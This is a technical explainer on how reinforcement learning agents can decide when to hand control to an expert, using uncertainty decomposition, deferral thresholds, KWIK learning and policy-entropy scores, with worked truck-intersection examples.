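# Which Reinforcement Learning Methods Know When to Ask for Help

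## When an agent should hand over control

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. A trained agent outputs an action in every situation, even one unlike anything in its training, and the action itself does not show whether the situation is unfamiliar. One remedy is deferral, in which the agent hands a decision, or control for a time, to an expert, who may be a person or a stand-in program. Deferral only works if the agent computes a number that rises when it is in a situation it cannot handle well.

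In *Ensemble Quantile Networks*, Hoel, Wolff and Laine (2021) trained agents to drive a simulated 12-metre truck across an intersection, yielding to crossing cars whose desired speed was at most 15 m/s. They then gradually raised that maximum to 25 m/s. In one test, a car approached at 23 m/s, and the agent, which had no deferral rule switched on, pulled out and collided with it.

The intersection holds another danger. In the training scenarios, obstacles hide part of the crossing road, and more practice won't help the agent predict whether a car will emerge. An expert who has met fast cars has knowledge that the agent lacks, but the expert can't see around the obstacle either. Slowing down there would be wise, but it takes caution rather than extra knowledge. A training method should therefore produce a number that rises for the fast car but stays low for the hidden one.

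### Terms from reinforcement learning

The state is the description of the situation that the agent receives at each step. For the truck, this is the position, speed and heading of every vehicle in view. An action is one of the choices available to the agent in that state. The truck can choose "stop", "cruise" or "go". The policy is the rule that turns a state into an action, or into a probability for each action. Training means improving the policy.

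The return is the discounted sum of rewards from a given moment on:

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, and $\gamma$, the discount factor, lies between 0 and 1. Hoel and colleagues gave the truck 10 points for getting across and −10 for a collision, with $\gamma = 0.95$ and steps of one second. A crossing fifteen seconds away is worth about 4.6 points now, and one thirty seconds away about 2.1, so the agent does not simply wait for an empty road. Discounting also keeps the sum finite in tasks that never end, as Murphy (2024) explains in *Reinforcement Learning*.

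A Q-value is the expected return of taking an action in a state and then following a given policy, $Q^\pi(s,a) = \mathbb{E}[G_t \mid s_t = s, a_t = a, \pi]$. Because it is an average, a Q-value of 5 can mean a guaranteed return of 5 or an equal chance of 1 or 9.

Agents rarely wait for the whole return before learning. In temporal-difference learning, the agent takes one step, observes the reward, and moves its value estimate towards that reward plus the discounted estimate for the next state, $s'$. For Q-values, the target is usually $r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')$. Because the agent learns partly from its own estimates, an error about one state spreads to the states that lead to it.

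### Ignorance and chance

Epistemic uncertainty comes from lack of knowledge, as with the fast car, and more relevant data would reduce it. More data does not reduce aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from randomness in the environment, as with the hidden car.

The word "relevant" matters in that definition, because a million more crossings at 15 m/s would teach the truck little about 25 m/s. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) proves a stronger result, that no amount of data from the situations of ordinary use will remove some uncertainties, although a single observation of a different kind removes them at once. Gillis and Trappenberg (2026), in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, call the split between the two kinds of uncertainty a modelling convention, since the same variability can fall on either side depending on the class of model and its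 inputs. If the truck had a feed from a roadside camera, for example, the hidden car would no longer be a matter of chance.

Within a fixed setup, though, there is an exact way to divide the total. Suppose the agent has $M$ models of the return in some state, and model $m$ predicts a mean $\mu_m$ and a variance $\sigma_m^2$. Write $\bar\mu$ for the average of the means. The law of total variance then gives

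$$\mathrm{Var}(G) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m}\sigma_m^2 \;+\; \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m}(\mu_m - \bar\mu)^2 .$$

By the law of total variance, total variance equals the mean of the variances within models plus the variance of the means across models. The within-model part estimates aleatoric uncertainty, and the between-model part estimates epistemic uncertainty. Depeweg, Hernández-Lobato and colleagues (2017) used the law this way in *Decomposition of Uncertainty in Bayesian Deep Learning for Efficient and Risk-sensitive Learning*, with reinforcement learning in mind.

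In state A, two models both predict a mean return of 5 with an outcome variance of 16, so the within-model variance is 16, the between-model variance is 0, and the total is 16. In state B, one model predicts exactly 1 and the other exactly 9, with no outcome variance, so the within-model variance is 0. The average prediction is again 5 and each model is 4 away from it, so the between-model variance is $(16+16)/2 = 16$. The total is 16 in both states, but only B's variance comes from ignorance. If one of the two models is right, a single visit to B reveals which one, while even a thousand visits to A would not reduce its variance.

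The problem is worse for any method that keeps only the blended forecast. Suppose the outcome in A is either 1 or 9 with equal probability, which gives a mean of 5 and a variance of 16. Averaging the two models then gives this same distribution in both states. The agent has to keep the models separate, because it can't distinguish A from B using any statistic of the blend, including variance, entropy and worst case.

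Some researchers would not call B a state of great ignorance. *Position* (Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci, 2025) discusses a learner that has narrowed a yes-or-no question down to two models, one certain of yes and one certain of no. The learner's epistemic uncertainty is at its maximum if the term means disagreement between the surviving models, but close to zero if it means the number of models that survive. The disagreement definition is more useful for deferral, because the agent may be wrong by 8 whichever model it trusts in B.

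Disagreement is still only a proxy for error. If both models predict exactly 5 and the true return is −10, the between-model variance is zero and the agent keeps control. In practice, the aleatoric and epistemic estimates can also rise and fall together, so an estimator with the right formula can still fail to separate the two kinds of uncertainty. Kirchhof and colleagues cite tests by Mucsányi and others, including one on an ensemble of image classifiers, where the rank correlation between the two estimates ranged from 0.8 to 0.999.

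Epistemic uncertainty can be separated from noise, at least on small problems. Depeweg and colleagues fitted a noisy curve to 750 points that left gaps in the data. The epistemic part of the uncertainty picked out the gaps, but total uncertainty did not. In this test they measured uncertainty with entropy, which splits in a similar way. They then used each measure to choose which new data to collect in a simulated environment with complicated noise. After 150 rounds, the test log-likelihood (higher is better) was 1.18 using the epistemic part and 0.57 using total uncertainty. On a task where the two measures behaved alike, the choice between them made little difference.

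### Five families of method

Policy-gradient methods adjust the policy directly, in the direction that raises the expected return. The action probabilities could serve as a trigger for handing over control. These methods often also train a second network, called a critic, whose estimate of the state's value could serve as another trigger.

Value-based methods learn Q-values and take the action with the highest one. The standard example, the deep Q-network (DQN), outputs one mean per action but no estimate of uncertainty (Charpentier, Senanayake and colleagues, 2022, *Disentangling Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty in Reinforcement Learning*).

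Distributional methods learn the whole distribution of the return, while a DQN learns only its mean. The spread of that distribution estimates the aleatoric part of the uncertainty, so it should be large in state A.

Ensemble methods train several networks on the same task, with different starting weights and often different samples of the data. The variance between their predictions, called ensemble disagreement, estimates the epistemic part of the uncertainty and should be large in state B.

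Posterior-sampling methods keep a probability distribution over possible answers given the data so far, then draw one answer and act as if it were true. The spread between draws is an estimate of epistemic uncertainty, and drawing answers this way, called Thompson sampling, makes the agent explore.

These families overlap heavily. Hoel and colleagues' most elaborate agent has ten networks, each learning a distribution of returns with a relative of Q-learning, and it follows one randomly chosen network in each training episode. It is therefore value-based, distributional, an ensemble and an approximate posterior sampler. Because of this overlap, an agent's family doesn't determine which number it compares with its threshold. Hoel and colleagues use the variance between the networks' mean returns. *Uncertainty Prioritized Experience Replay* (2025), which also uses an ensemble of distributional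 agents, measures disagreement at each quantile of the return and averages over the quantiles. If two networks agree on the mean but differ on the spread, the variance of the means is zero but the quantile score is positive.

### Deferring at a threshold

The simplest way to turn uncertainty into a request for help is threshold deferral. The agent computes a trigger score for each decision, defers to an expert if the score exceeds a fixed threshold, and otherwise acts. For the truck, the expert is a short backup program that chooses "stop" whenever the truck can still halt before the intersection. *ReDAct* (2026) applies the same scheme to language models. A small, cheap model proposes each action, and a larger one takes over the step if the proposal's uncertainty score is too high. The threshold approximates an ideal rule, given in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026), that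 the agent should defer when its expected loss exceeds the expert's plus a penalty for asking.

With threshold deferral, an agent can make a needless request, asking the expert about a case it could have handled, or miss a request and keep control of a case it could not handle. Lowering the threshold reduces missed requests but increases needless ones, so results at one threshold are of little use in judging how good the score is.

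For that reason, many studies report the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the chance that the score ranks a random unfamiliar case above a random familiar one, with ties counted as half. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. For example, if four unfamiliar cases score 9, 8, 7 and 2, and four familiar ones score 5, 4, 3 and 1, the score correctly orders 13 of the 16 pairs of one unfamiliar and one familiar case, for an AUROC of 0.81.

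That sounds decent, and a threshold of 6 does catch three of the four unfamiliar cases without a single needless request. But catching the last one means dropping the threshold below 2, and then three of the four familiar cases trigger requests as well. The false-positive rate at a fixed detection rate exposes this. Researchers set the threshold so that the score catches, typically, 95% of unfamiliar cases, and report the share of familiar cases that also exceed it. A useless score gets about 0.95 on this measure, according to *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of detectors for reinforcement learning, and lower is better. (Beware the label "FPR95". *Out-of-Distribution Detection on Graphs* (2025) uses it for the share of unfamiliar cases that slip through when 95% of familiar ones pass, which is a different quantity.)

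When unfamiliar cases are rare, a system can have good detection and false-alarm rates and still be unworkable. AUROC looks too optimistic in this situation, according to *What Information Matters?* (2026). Suppose one decision in a thousand is unfamiliar, and the score catches 95% of those while flagging 5% of the rest. Over 100,000 decisions, the expert receives 95 justified requests and 4,995 needless ones. Only about one request in 54 is useful, so the expert would soon stop paying attention.

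Another common test measures how well the agent performs on the decisions it keeps. *Post-hoc Epistemic Uncertainty for Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) points out that handing off inherently ambiguous cases also improves this score. An agent that deferred in state A and never in state B could therefore score well without detecting any ignorance.

### Ranking and calibration

AUROC measures only ranking. Calibration is how closely estimated uncertainty matches the size or frequency of actual errors. If a model assigns 80% confidence to a set of predictions, about 80% of them should be right. If an agent estimates a variance of 16, its squared errors should average about 16.

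A score can have either property without the other. Multiplying every score by ten keeps each pair in the same order, so the AUROC does not change. *Prefix-Safe Bayesian Belief Tracking for LLM Reasoning Reliability* (2026) proves this for any strictly increasing rescaling. But a variance that was calibrated before the multiplication would be ten times too large, and a threshold chosen for the old scale would send nearly everything to the expert. Conversely, a model that predicts a 10% chance of failure in every situation is perfectly calibrated if one situation in ten ends in failure, but it doesn't help an agent choose when to ask.

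Ranking ability is harder to obtain than calibration. *The Manokhin Probability Matrix* (2026) shows that order-preserving adjustments after training can repair calibration but cannot add ranking ability that the model lacks. Deployment needs both, and it must also account for how serious each kind of error is, since missing a fast car is worse than stopping unnecessarily. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) argues that AUROC ignores calibration and cannot reflect such differences between errors.

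An agent most needs to ask for help under distribution shift, when the situations in use differ from those in training. Adjusting its score may not help in those situations, because the adjustment requires cases with known outcomes, which come mostly from familiar situations. Gillis and Trappenberg warn that good calibration in familiar situations only weakly predicts behaviour under distribution shift.

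## What a request for help should depend on in theory

An agent should ask for help when the help is worth more than it costs. In a state $s$, let $V_A(s)$ be the expected return if the agent makes the next decision itself, and $V_E(s)$ the expected return if the expert makes it. Both count everything that happens afterwards, including later requests. If asking costs $c$, in units of reward, then deferring is worth $V_E(s) - c$ and acting alone is worth $V_A(s)$. Deferring is better exactly when

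$$V_E(s) - V_A(s) > c .$$

The left side is the gain from asking. Uncertainty appears nowhere in the rule.

*Differentiable Learning Under Triage* (Okati, De and Gomez-Rodriguez, 2021) proves a version of this for one-off predictions, where a human can take only a fixed share of the cases. The best policy hands over a case when the model's expected loss exceeds the human's by more than a threshold. The threshold rises as the human's capacity shrinks. With enough capacity it is zero, and the human takes every case they would handle better.

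The cost of asking can change from moment to moment. In *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026), a language model passes queries to experts who have a backlog. The cost of each request includes the delay it adds to later ones, so the best threshold for asking depends on the time and the length of the queue. An inaccurate expert can also be worth asking. *A Query Is Not a Commitment* (Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a weather model that tracks daily changes well but always forecasts too high. Its raw answer may not be worth the cost, but a learner that can subtract the bias may still benefit from asking.

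### Why epistemic uncertainty is only a proxy

Suppose the truck from the previous section has two equally credible models of the intersection. "Stop" is worth 1 in every case below, and asking for help subtracts 1.

| Situation | Return of "go" under each model | Variance between models | Agent alone | Expert | Gain | Ask? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast car, expert knows fast cars | 8 and −4 | 36 | 2 | 4.5 | 2.5 | Yes |
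| Fast car, expert has never met one | 8 and −4 | 36 | 2 | 2 | 0 | No |
| Slow car of an unfamiliar shape | 8 and 2 | 9 | 5 | 5 | 0 | No |
| Hidden car, expert has a roadside camera | 2 and 2 | 0 | 2 | 4.5 | 2.5 | Yes |

With the fast car, the agent goes because it expects an average return of 2 from going and 1 from stopping. An expert who knows which model is right goes when going returns 8 and otherwise stops for a return of 1, averaging 4.5. An expert who has never encountered a fast car can only make the same guess as the agent. With the oddly shaped car, the models disagree about the return, but going beats stopping in both, so knowing which model is right wouldn't change the agent's choice.

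In the hidden-car case, the agent knows from long practice that going brings 8 half the time and −4 half the time, so its models agree on a mean of 2. The camera shows the expert which outcome will occur. No threshold on the variance gets all four cases right, because the two fast-car cases have the same variance but need different answers, and the hidden-car case has the lowest variance but still merits a request.

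A proxy can still be useful. *The Algorithmic Automation Problem* (2019) compared ways of dividing images between an algorithm and human experts. Handing over the images on which the algorithm was least certain gave better results than leaving everything to either side. Predicting the algorithm's errors and the humans' errors separately, and ranking images by the difference, did better still. (The uncertainty score there did not separate ignorance from chance.)

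### Measuring what an ideal expert would add

Epistemic uncertainty is the right basis for a request when the expert knows everything about the environment except how chance events will turn out. Franc and Paplham (2025) worked this out in *Epistemic Reject Option Prediction* for predictors that may decline to answer. They define regret as the predictor's expected error minus that of the best possible predictor, which knows the true probabilities. If declining carries a fixed penalty on this scale, the best policy is to decline whenever the expected regret exceeds that penalty. For squared error, expected regret equals the variance of the mean across plausible models. Variance corresponds less closely to regret for an agent that chooses between actions. In the example of the oddly shaped car, the variance is 9 but the agent loses nothing.

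One of their examples is a straight-line relationship with noise that grows along the line. The ten training points cluster around zero, but a rule that withholds predictions when total uncertainty exceeds 2 withholds one even there, because the noise variance at zero is already 2.66. The epistemic part at that point is only about 0.3, so someone who knew the true line could barely improve on the prediction.

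This gives a way to check the usual tests of epistemic uncertainty, as Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues (2026) did in *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty*. Researchers mostly judge a score by out-of-distribution detection or by active learning, in which a model chooses which examples to have labelled next. Each task has its own best possible score:

- For out-of-distribution detection, it is $p_{\text{ood}}(x)/p_{\text{id}}(x)$, which compares how common an input is among unfamiliar and familiar cases. The model's predictions, right or wrong, play no part in it.
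- For active learning, it is the expected fall in error over all inputs once the model has retrained with the new label. A model may do badly on an input so rare that labelling it hardly improves the average.

Common epistemic scores, such as the variance between models, estimate neither of these. They estimate regret at the input in question. (There is an exception: if the aim of active learning is to gain information about the model's parameters, the best score does equal expected regret under logarithmic loss.)

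Paplhám and colleagues therefore propose to measure regret directly. They let the model keep only the inputs with the lowest scores, calculate its average regret on those, and repeat this for every possible share of inputs kept. They then rescale the area under the resulting curve so that a perfect ordering gets 0 and a random one gets 1. The calculation needs the true probabilities, which they approximated using datasets with many human labels per item. One of these, CIFAR-10H, has about fifty labels for each of 10,000 small images.

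They ranked fourteen methods this way. On CIFAR-10H, the ranking by regret had a correlation of only 0.18 with the ranking by detection of similar but unfamiliar images, and 0.04 with the ranking for very different images. Chance variation between training runs doesn't explain these low correlations, since two runs of the regret test correlated at 0.93. On a dataset of faces and apparent ages, the correlations with detection were higher, at 0.64 and 0.47. The ranking by active learning correlated poorly with the regret ranking on both datasets (0.18 and −0.08). The ranking by total error on the cases a model keeps matched the regret ranking most closely (0.96 and 0.92), mainly because total error and regret happen to order most of these inputs alike.

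According to the same work, a high correlation between aleatoric and epistemic estimates may be accurate, because the true quantities correlate at 0.87 on CIFAR-10H. But current methods also did poorly on the two datasets where total error and regret clearly differ. The best weighted sum of a method's two estimates came only 4% and 9% closer to the optimum than the better of the two alone. All of these tests used images and involved no later decisions, whereas an agent's regret also depends on the states its action leads to.

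### Deferring before the damage

Asking only once things have gone wrong may be too late. Joshi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez (2022), in *Learning-to-defer for sequential medical decision-making under uncertainty*, compare deferring now with waiting one more step. Their agent has a fixed treatment policy and records of what clinicians did. It defers if

$$P\big(V_{\text{agent now}} < V_{\text{expert now}} - c\big) > \tau .$$

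Both values allow for later deferrals. To estimate the probability, the method draws many models of how patients respond that are plausible given the records. For each model, it computes both values by working backwards from the end of treatment. It then counts how often the expert's value is higher by more than $c$.

In a synthetic test, one state carries a penalty of −5, and the agent's policy makes bad choices in three states on the way there. The full method defers in those three states, while a version that uses only the immediate reward defers in the penalty state. The other tests used a diabetes simulator, with a program as the clinician, and HIV treatment records, with a recommended course of treatment as the expert. Higher values are better and exclude the cost of asking.

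| Task | Agent alone | Expert alone | With deferral | Share of decisions deferred | With deferral, using one model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | −1.80 | 5.49 | 8.03 | 51% | 8.01 |
| Diabetes simulator | 13.20 | 34.24 | 36.93 | 40% | 36.68 |
| HIV, first case | 5.84 | 14.12 | 14.79 | 34% | 9.31 |
| HIV, second case | 3.29 | 5.63 | 8.75 | 46% | 6.49 |

The combination scored higher than the expert alone on every task, though in the first HIV case the difference is within the margin of error. Joshi and colleagues also measured how much of the variance in the outcome came from epistemic uncertainty at the first deferral of a sample run. The share was about 1% in both the synthetic task and the diabetes simulator. A trigger based on epistemic variance might well not have fired there, even though the expert was likely to do better. Epistemic uncertainty still mattered in the HIV tests,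 where performance fell considerably when the agent used one model instead of many, because it then treated its single estimate of the gain as certain.

### "Knows what it knows" learning

All these rules need an estimate of how well the agent and the expert will do. *Knows What It Knows* (Li, Littman and Walsh, 2008) introduces a framework called KWIK, in which the learner only has to work out whether its data determine the answer. The learner starts with a set of candidate functions, one of which is correct. At each step an adversary picks an input, and the learner must either predict the output to within $\varepsilon$ or answer "I don't know". If it answers "I don't know", it observes the output, possibly with noise. A single inaccurate prediction fails the run, and the probability of failure must not exceed $\delta$. The number of "I don't know" answers must also stay within a fixed bound,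 since otherwise the learner could give that answer every time.

When outputs have no noise, the simplest such learner keeps every rule that fits the data so far. If the remaining rules agree on an input, it gives their answer. If they disagree, it outputs "I don't know" and receives the true output, which rules out at least one of them. With $N$ possible rules, it therefore asks for help at most $N-1$ times. Ensemble disagreement roughly imitates this procedure.

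A KWIK learner correctly stops asking for help once it can state the probability of an outcome accurately, even though the outcome itself is still random. To learn the probability that a biased coin lands heads to within $\varepsilon$, with a risk of failure of at most $\delta$, it needs $\frac{1}{2\varepsilon^2}\ln\frac{2}{\delta}$ flips. For an accuracy of 0.1 and a 5% risk of failure, that is 185 flips.

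It also distinguishes what an agent hasn't tried from what it can't predict. In another example, an agent pays to travel along the edges of a network, and the price of each edge is an unknown weighted sum of three features. The agent has paid 3 for an edge with features (1, 1, 1) and 1 for an edge with (1, 0, 0). It has never used the edge (0, 1, 1), but it can work out that the price is 3 − 1 = 2. The edge (0, 0, 1) is also new, but the data don't determine its price, so the agent should answer "I don't know" only for that edge.

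*The Utility of Abstaining in Binary Classification* (2015) describes a worst case in which a learner this strict needs $2^n - 1$ examples before it is sure, which is over a million when $n$ is 20. *Online Learning with Abstention* (2017) explains that, if the learner sees the true output every time, KWIK is the special case in which the penalty for an error is infinite and the penalty for abstaining is finite. With those penalties, the cost-benefit rule justifies a request whenever there is any chance of an error that the expert would avoid.

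KWIK came out of work on exploration, where "I don't know" is a reason to visit a state rather than ask for help. *Exploring compact reinforcement-learning representations with linear regression* (2012) describes how an agent can use a KWIK learner to seek out the states it cannot yet predict. Seeking out those states is dangerous if a single visit can wreck the truck.

### Learning when some errors are irreversible

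Suppose an agent faces two unknown actions on its first step, one leading to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. The agent can find out which is which only by trying one, and it can't undo that choice. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2026) calls this the "Heaven or Hell" problem. Most theory avoids it by assuming that the agent can always recover or start again. The paper instead assumes that the agent can ask an expert, called a mentor, what to do in the current state.

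The agent starts with no knowledge of the environment, never gets a reset and may never see the same state twice. It doesn't observe rewards, so it learns only from the answers of an expert, who may be imperfect. Regret here means the expert's total reward minus the agent's, when both start from the same state and each continues from the states its own actions lead to.

The agent can learn from an answer only if the answer also applies to similar states. Let $\mu(s,a)$ be the chance of avoiding catastrophe after action $a$ in state $s$, and let $\pi(s)$ be the expert's action there. Plaut and colleagues assume that

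$$\big|\mu(s,\pi(s)) - \mu(s,\pi(s'))\big| \le L\,\lVert s-s'\rVert .$$

Under this assumption, applying the expert's advice for $s'$ in $s$ changes the chance of avoiding catastrophe by at most $L$ times the distance between the two states. With $L = 0.5$ and a distance of 0.02, that is at most one percentage point. Whether the assumption holds depends on how the agent encodes its situation. Spots of 3 mm and 3.1 mm on an X-ray usually carry a similar cancer risk, so an encoding can place them close together. If the risk jumped at 3 mm, a suitable encoding would have to place them far apart.

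An ordinary learning algorithm proposes an action at each step. The current state counts as familiar for that action if it is within $\varepsilon$ of an earlier state where the agent asked for help because the state was unfamiliar and the expert chose the same action. If the current state is unfamiliar, the agent asks for help. Otherwise it takes the proposed action, except that it occasionally asks at random times to help the algorithm improve.

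The main theorem states that the regret and the number of requests over $T$ steps both grow no faster than about $T^{(2n+1)/(2n+2)}$, where $n$ is the number of dimensions of the state. Since the exponent is below 1, the average regret per step and the share of steps with a request both shrink towards zero as $T$ grows. The earlier *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024) showed that such an agent can avoid catastrophe, but gave no guarantee about reward.

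The case $n = 1$ shows where the exponent comes from. The agent sets $\varepsilon = T^{-1/2}$ and makes about $T^{3/4}$ random requests, which limits the algorithm to roughly $T^{1/4}$ errors. Each error happens close to an endorsed state, so it adds at most $L\varepsilon$ to the chance of catastrophe. The total added risk is about $T^{1/4} \times T^{-1/2} = T^{-1/4}$, which goes to zero as $T$ grows. A catastrophe can lose the agent at most $T$ steps of reward, so the regret is at most about $T^{3/4}$.

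The guarantee weakens quickly as the dimension $n$ increases. Ignoring constant factors, a million steps require about 32,000 requests when $n = 1$ and about 530,000 when $n = 10$. Plaut and colleagues say the algorithm is not ready for practical use.

This agent uses distance to calculate an upper limit on what it could lose by not asking for help, and it asks when that limit is too high. It never estimates the gain from asking, so it will ask in unfamiliar states that are harmless.

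### Caution learned from an ensemble

In both frameworks so far, asking is a separate move with its own rule. *Learning to Be Cautious* (Mohammedalamen, Morrill and colleagues, 2021) makes it an ordinary action whose value the agent has to discover. The agent sees a handwritten digit and picks one of eleven actions. It earns 1 for naming the digit correctly and 0 for naming it wrongly. The eleventh action, "ask for help", always earns 0.25, but the agent isn't told that this action is special.

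They trained 2,000 networks to predict the rewards. A robust planning method then repeatedly drew 20 of these networks and improved the policy against whichever gave it the lowest value. All the networks had learned that the eleventh action, asking for help, earns 0.25 for any image. For a picture of a boot, their predictions for the other ten actions differed, and at least some networks predicted a low reward for each of those actions, so asking became the safest choice.

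When the robust method planned for one image at a time, it asked for help on 89% of clothing images, 68% of letters and 2% of new digits. Many of the letters it did not ask about look like digits, such as "o" and "s". An agent that relied on a single network asked for help on less than 2% of clothing images. When the robust method planned one policy for all the clothing images together, it asked for help on 29% of them, so the result depends heavily on the set-up.

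The agent also has to learn that help is reliable. With 1% of the training images and some noise in the rewards, making the planner more pessimistic no longer led to more requests, because the networks had too little data to produce similar estimates of the value of asking. The method also handles only uncertainty about rewards, and it requires a known model of state transitions and an exact evaluation of every policy.

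### Assumptions that deep networks break

The KWIK guarantee holds only if the learner considers every rule that fits the data and the true rule is among them. An ensemble of ten networks contains at most ten such rules, and the networks may make the same mistakes because they have the same design and training method. Li and colleagues left open what to do when the true rule is outside the class of rules the learner considers.

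Plaut and colleagues assume that the agent can measure distances between states perfectly, which they compare to having a perfect out-of-distribution detector. A deep network has no such measure, because it learns its encoding from familiar states and may discard the feature that makes a new state dangerous. The medical method requires a probability distribution over models of the environment. This distribution can be calculated exactly for simple models but has to be approximated for deep networks.

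The cost-benefit rule is hard to apply because the agent has to estimate $V_A$ and $V_E$ from past data. Okati and colleagues face this problem even with one-off predictions. Nobody knows the model's or the human's error on a new case, so they train a second model to predict which cases to hand over. In an unfamiliar state, that second model is as far from its training data as the first. The best argument for using epistemic uncertainty as a trigger, despite its flaws, is that it can indicate when the agent's estimate of the gain is unreliable. In familiar states the agent has the data to estimate the gain directly, and in the examples of the hidden car and the expert with a camera, only that estimate would lead it to ask.

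## Policy-gradient and plain value-based agents

Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used policy-gradient method, trains two outputs. The actor gives each action $a$ a score $z_a$, called a logit, and a softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

$$\pi(a\mid s) = \frac{e^{z_a}}{\sum_b e^{z_b}} .$$

The critic outputs a single number, $V(s)$, which estimates the average return from the state. The training rule doesn't support reading the action probabilities as confidence, so an agent that gives "go" 99.9% isn't necessarily more confident than one that gives it 51%.

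### What the policy gradient trains

Training changes the network's weights $\theta$ in the direction that raises the expected return, $J$. As Hausknecht and Wagener (2022), in *Consistent Dropout for Policy Gradient Reinforcement Learning*, write it, that direction is

$$\nabla J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{s\sim d^\pi}\,\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}\big[A(s,a)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a\mid s)\big].$$

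Here $d^\pi$ describes how often the policy visits each state, and the advantage, $A(s,a) = Q(s,a) - V(s)$, is how much better an action is than the policy's average. PPO also limits the size of each step. Once an action's new probability leaves a narrow range, such as 0.8 to 1.2 times the old probability, moving it further out doesn't improve PPO's objective.

With two actions, where the first has probability $p$, the expected push on the first logit is $p(1-p)(Q_1 - Q_2)$. If the first action is better, even slightly, enough training drives $p$ towards 1. If the actions are equally good, the push is zero and $p$ stays at whatever value it reached by chance. The expression does not include the amount of data behind $Q_1$ and $Q_2$. A state that the policy never visits has no weight in $d^\pi$, so its action probabilities are a side effect of what the network learned in other states.

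Suppose PPO trained the truck from the earlier sections to choose between "stop" and "go". In a state it has met thousands of times, both actions are equally good and their logits are equal. The action entropy, $H(\pi) = -\sum_a \pi(a\mid s)\ln\pi(a\mid s)$, is then $\ln 2 = 0.69$, the maximum for two actions. When the truck meets a car faster than any in training, the network happens to output a logit of 8 for "go" and 0 for "stop". "Go" then has a probability of 0.9997, and the entropy is about 0.003. If the agent asks the expert for help whenever entropy exceeds a threshold between these two values, it will ask in the familiar state but act alone when it meets the fast car.

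Many implementations add an entropy bonus, $\beta H(\pi)$, to the training objective to encourage exploration and keep the policy from becoming overconfident. In a visited state, the probabilities then settle where $z_1 - z_2 = (Q_1 - Q_2)/\beta$. Actions of equal value get 50% each, while a clear difference in value still produces near certainty. With the bonus, entropy therefore measures how much the choice matters relative to $\beta$. The bonus acts only in states the agent visits, so it raises entropy in familiar states, where a trigger score should be low.

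When actions are continuous, such as a steering angle, entropy can be useless for deciding when to ask for help. The policy usually outputs the centre of a bell curve, and in many implementations the width is one learned number shared by all states. The curve's entropy depends only on its width, so in those implementations it is the same in every state.

This algebra proves that training does not force entropy to rise in unfamiliar states, but only experiments can show how often it rises there anyway. In *Policy Entropy for Out-of-Distribution Classification*, Sedlmeier, Müller and colleagues (2020) reasonably expected that it would. Acting well usually means not acting at random, so entropy should fall in the states an agent practises and stay higher elsewhere. They trained PPO on four levels of CoinRun, a platform game that generates its own levels, and compared entropy on those levels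 with entropy on new ones. They repeated this 40 times and kept the eight policies that reached the maximum return.

Entropy fell during training, but the median AUROC of the eight final policies was only 0.63, with a range from 0.52 to 0.76. The same networks had scored 0.74 after their first update, when they could barely play, which was better than three detectors that did not use the policy (0.65 to 0.69). Sedlmeier and colleagues suggest that the network first learns general features of the image and later concentrates on those that matter for reward, which may be less useful for spotting a new level. The policy may also have been able to handle some of the new states, where their test counted low entropy as a miss.

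### Confidence far from the training data

A network can realistically produce logits of 8 and 0 in an unfamiliar state. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* that classifiers built from ReLU units, a very common kind, become arbitrarily confident as inputs get more extreme. A ReLU unit outputs its input if it is positive and zero otherwise. A network of these units divides the input space into finitely many regions, and within each region every logit is a linear function of the input plus a constant.

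Multiplying an input by a larger and larger number $\alpha$ eventually moves it into a region that it never leaves. There, the gaps between logits change at a constant rate as $\alpha$ grows, so one logit exceeds the others by more and more, and its probability approaches 1. If the gap between two logits starts at zero and grows by 0.4 for each unit of $\alpha$, the larger of the two probabilities is 98.2% at $\alpha = 10$ and 99.97% at $\alpha = 20$. The proof requires that no two logits have identical slopes in the region, and Hein and colleagues could hardly imagine a normally trained network that broke this condition. Charpentier and colleagues point out that the result applies to the policies of PPO and A2C, a related policy-gradient method, when they use standard ReLU networks.

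The theorem requires inputs that can grow without bound. Pixel values are bounded, so it doesn't apply directly to agents that see images, although Hein and colleagues could still construct images that produced high confidence. The theorem also describes only the limit as all features grow together. If a car travels at 25 m/s instead of 15 m/s, one feature grows by two thirds, and the theorem doesn't determine the truck's confidence after a change of that size.

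Adjusting the outputs afterwards won't solve the problem. Temperature scaling, which divides all logits by a constant, only moves the point at which confidence becomes extreme. Changing the network can help. Hein and colleagues show that radial basis function networks, whose units respond only near stored examples, return to almost equal probabilities far away. For images, they also trained ordinary networks to give equal probabilities on noise, including the worst-case noise in a small neighbourhood, and this lowered confidence on unrelated photographs too. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) adds an extra class to the classifier and proves that, in a ReLU network, this class dominates the original ones far from the data. An agent could treat this class as a request for help. Neither paper tests its remedy on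 a reinforcement learning agent, where the familiar problem of ties would remain anyway.

### Other scores from a single policy

*Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) compares several other scores as triggers for handing over control. The maximum probability is the probability of the most likely action, and the margin is the difference between the two highest probabilities. The maximum logit is the largest $z_a$ before the softmax. The energy is $-\ln\sum_a e^{z_a}$. Low values of the first three scores indicate uncertainty, as do high values of the energy.

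| Logits | Maximum probability | Margin | Entropy | Maximum logit | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.69 | 0 | −0.69 |
| 8 and 8 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.69 | 8 | −8.69 |
| 8 and 0 | 0.9997 | 0.9993 | 0.003 | 8 | −8.0003 |

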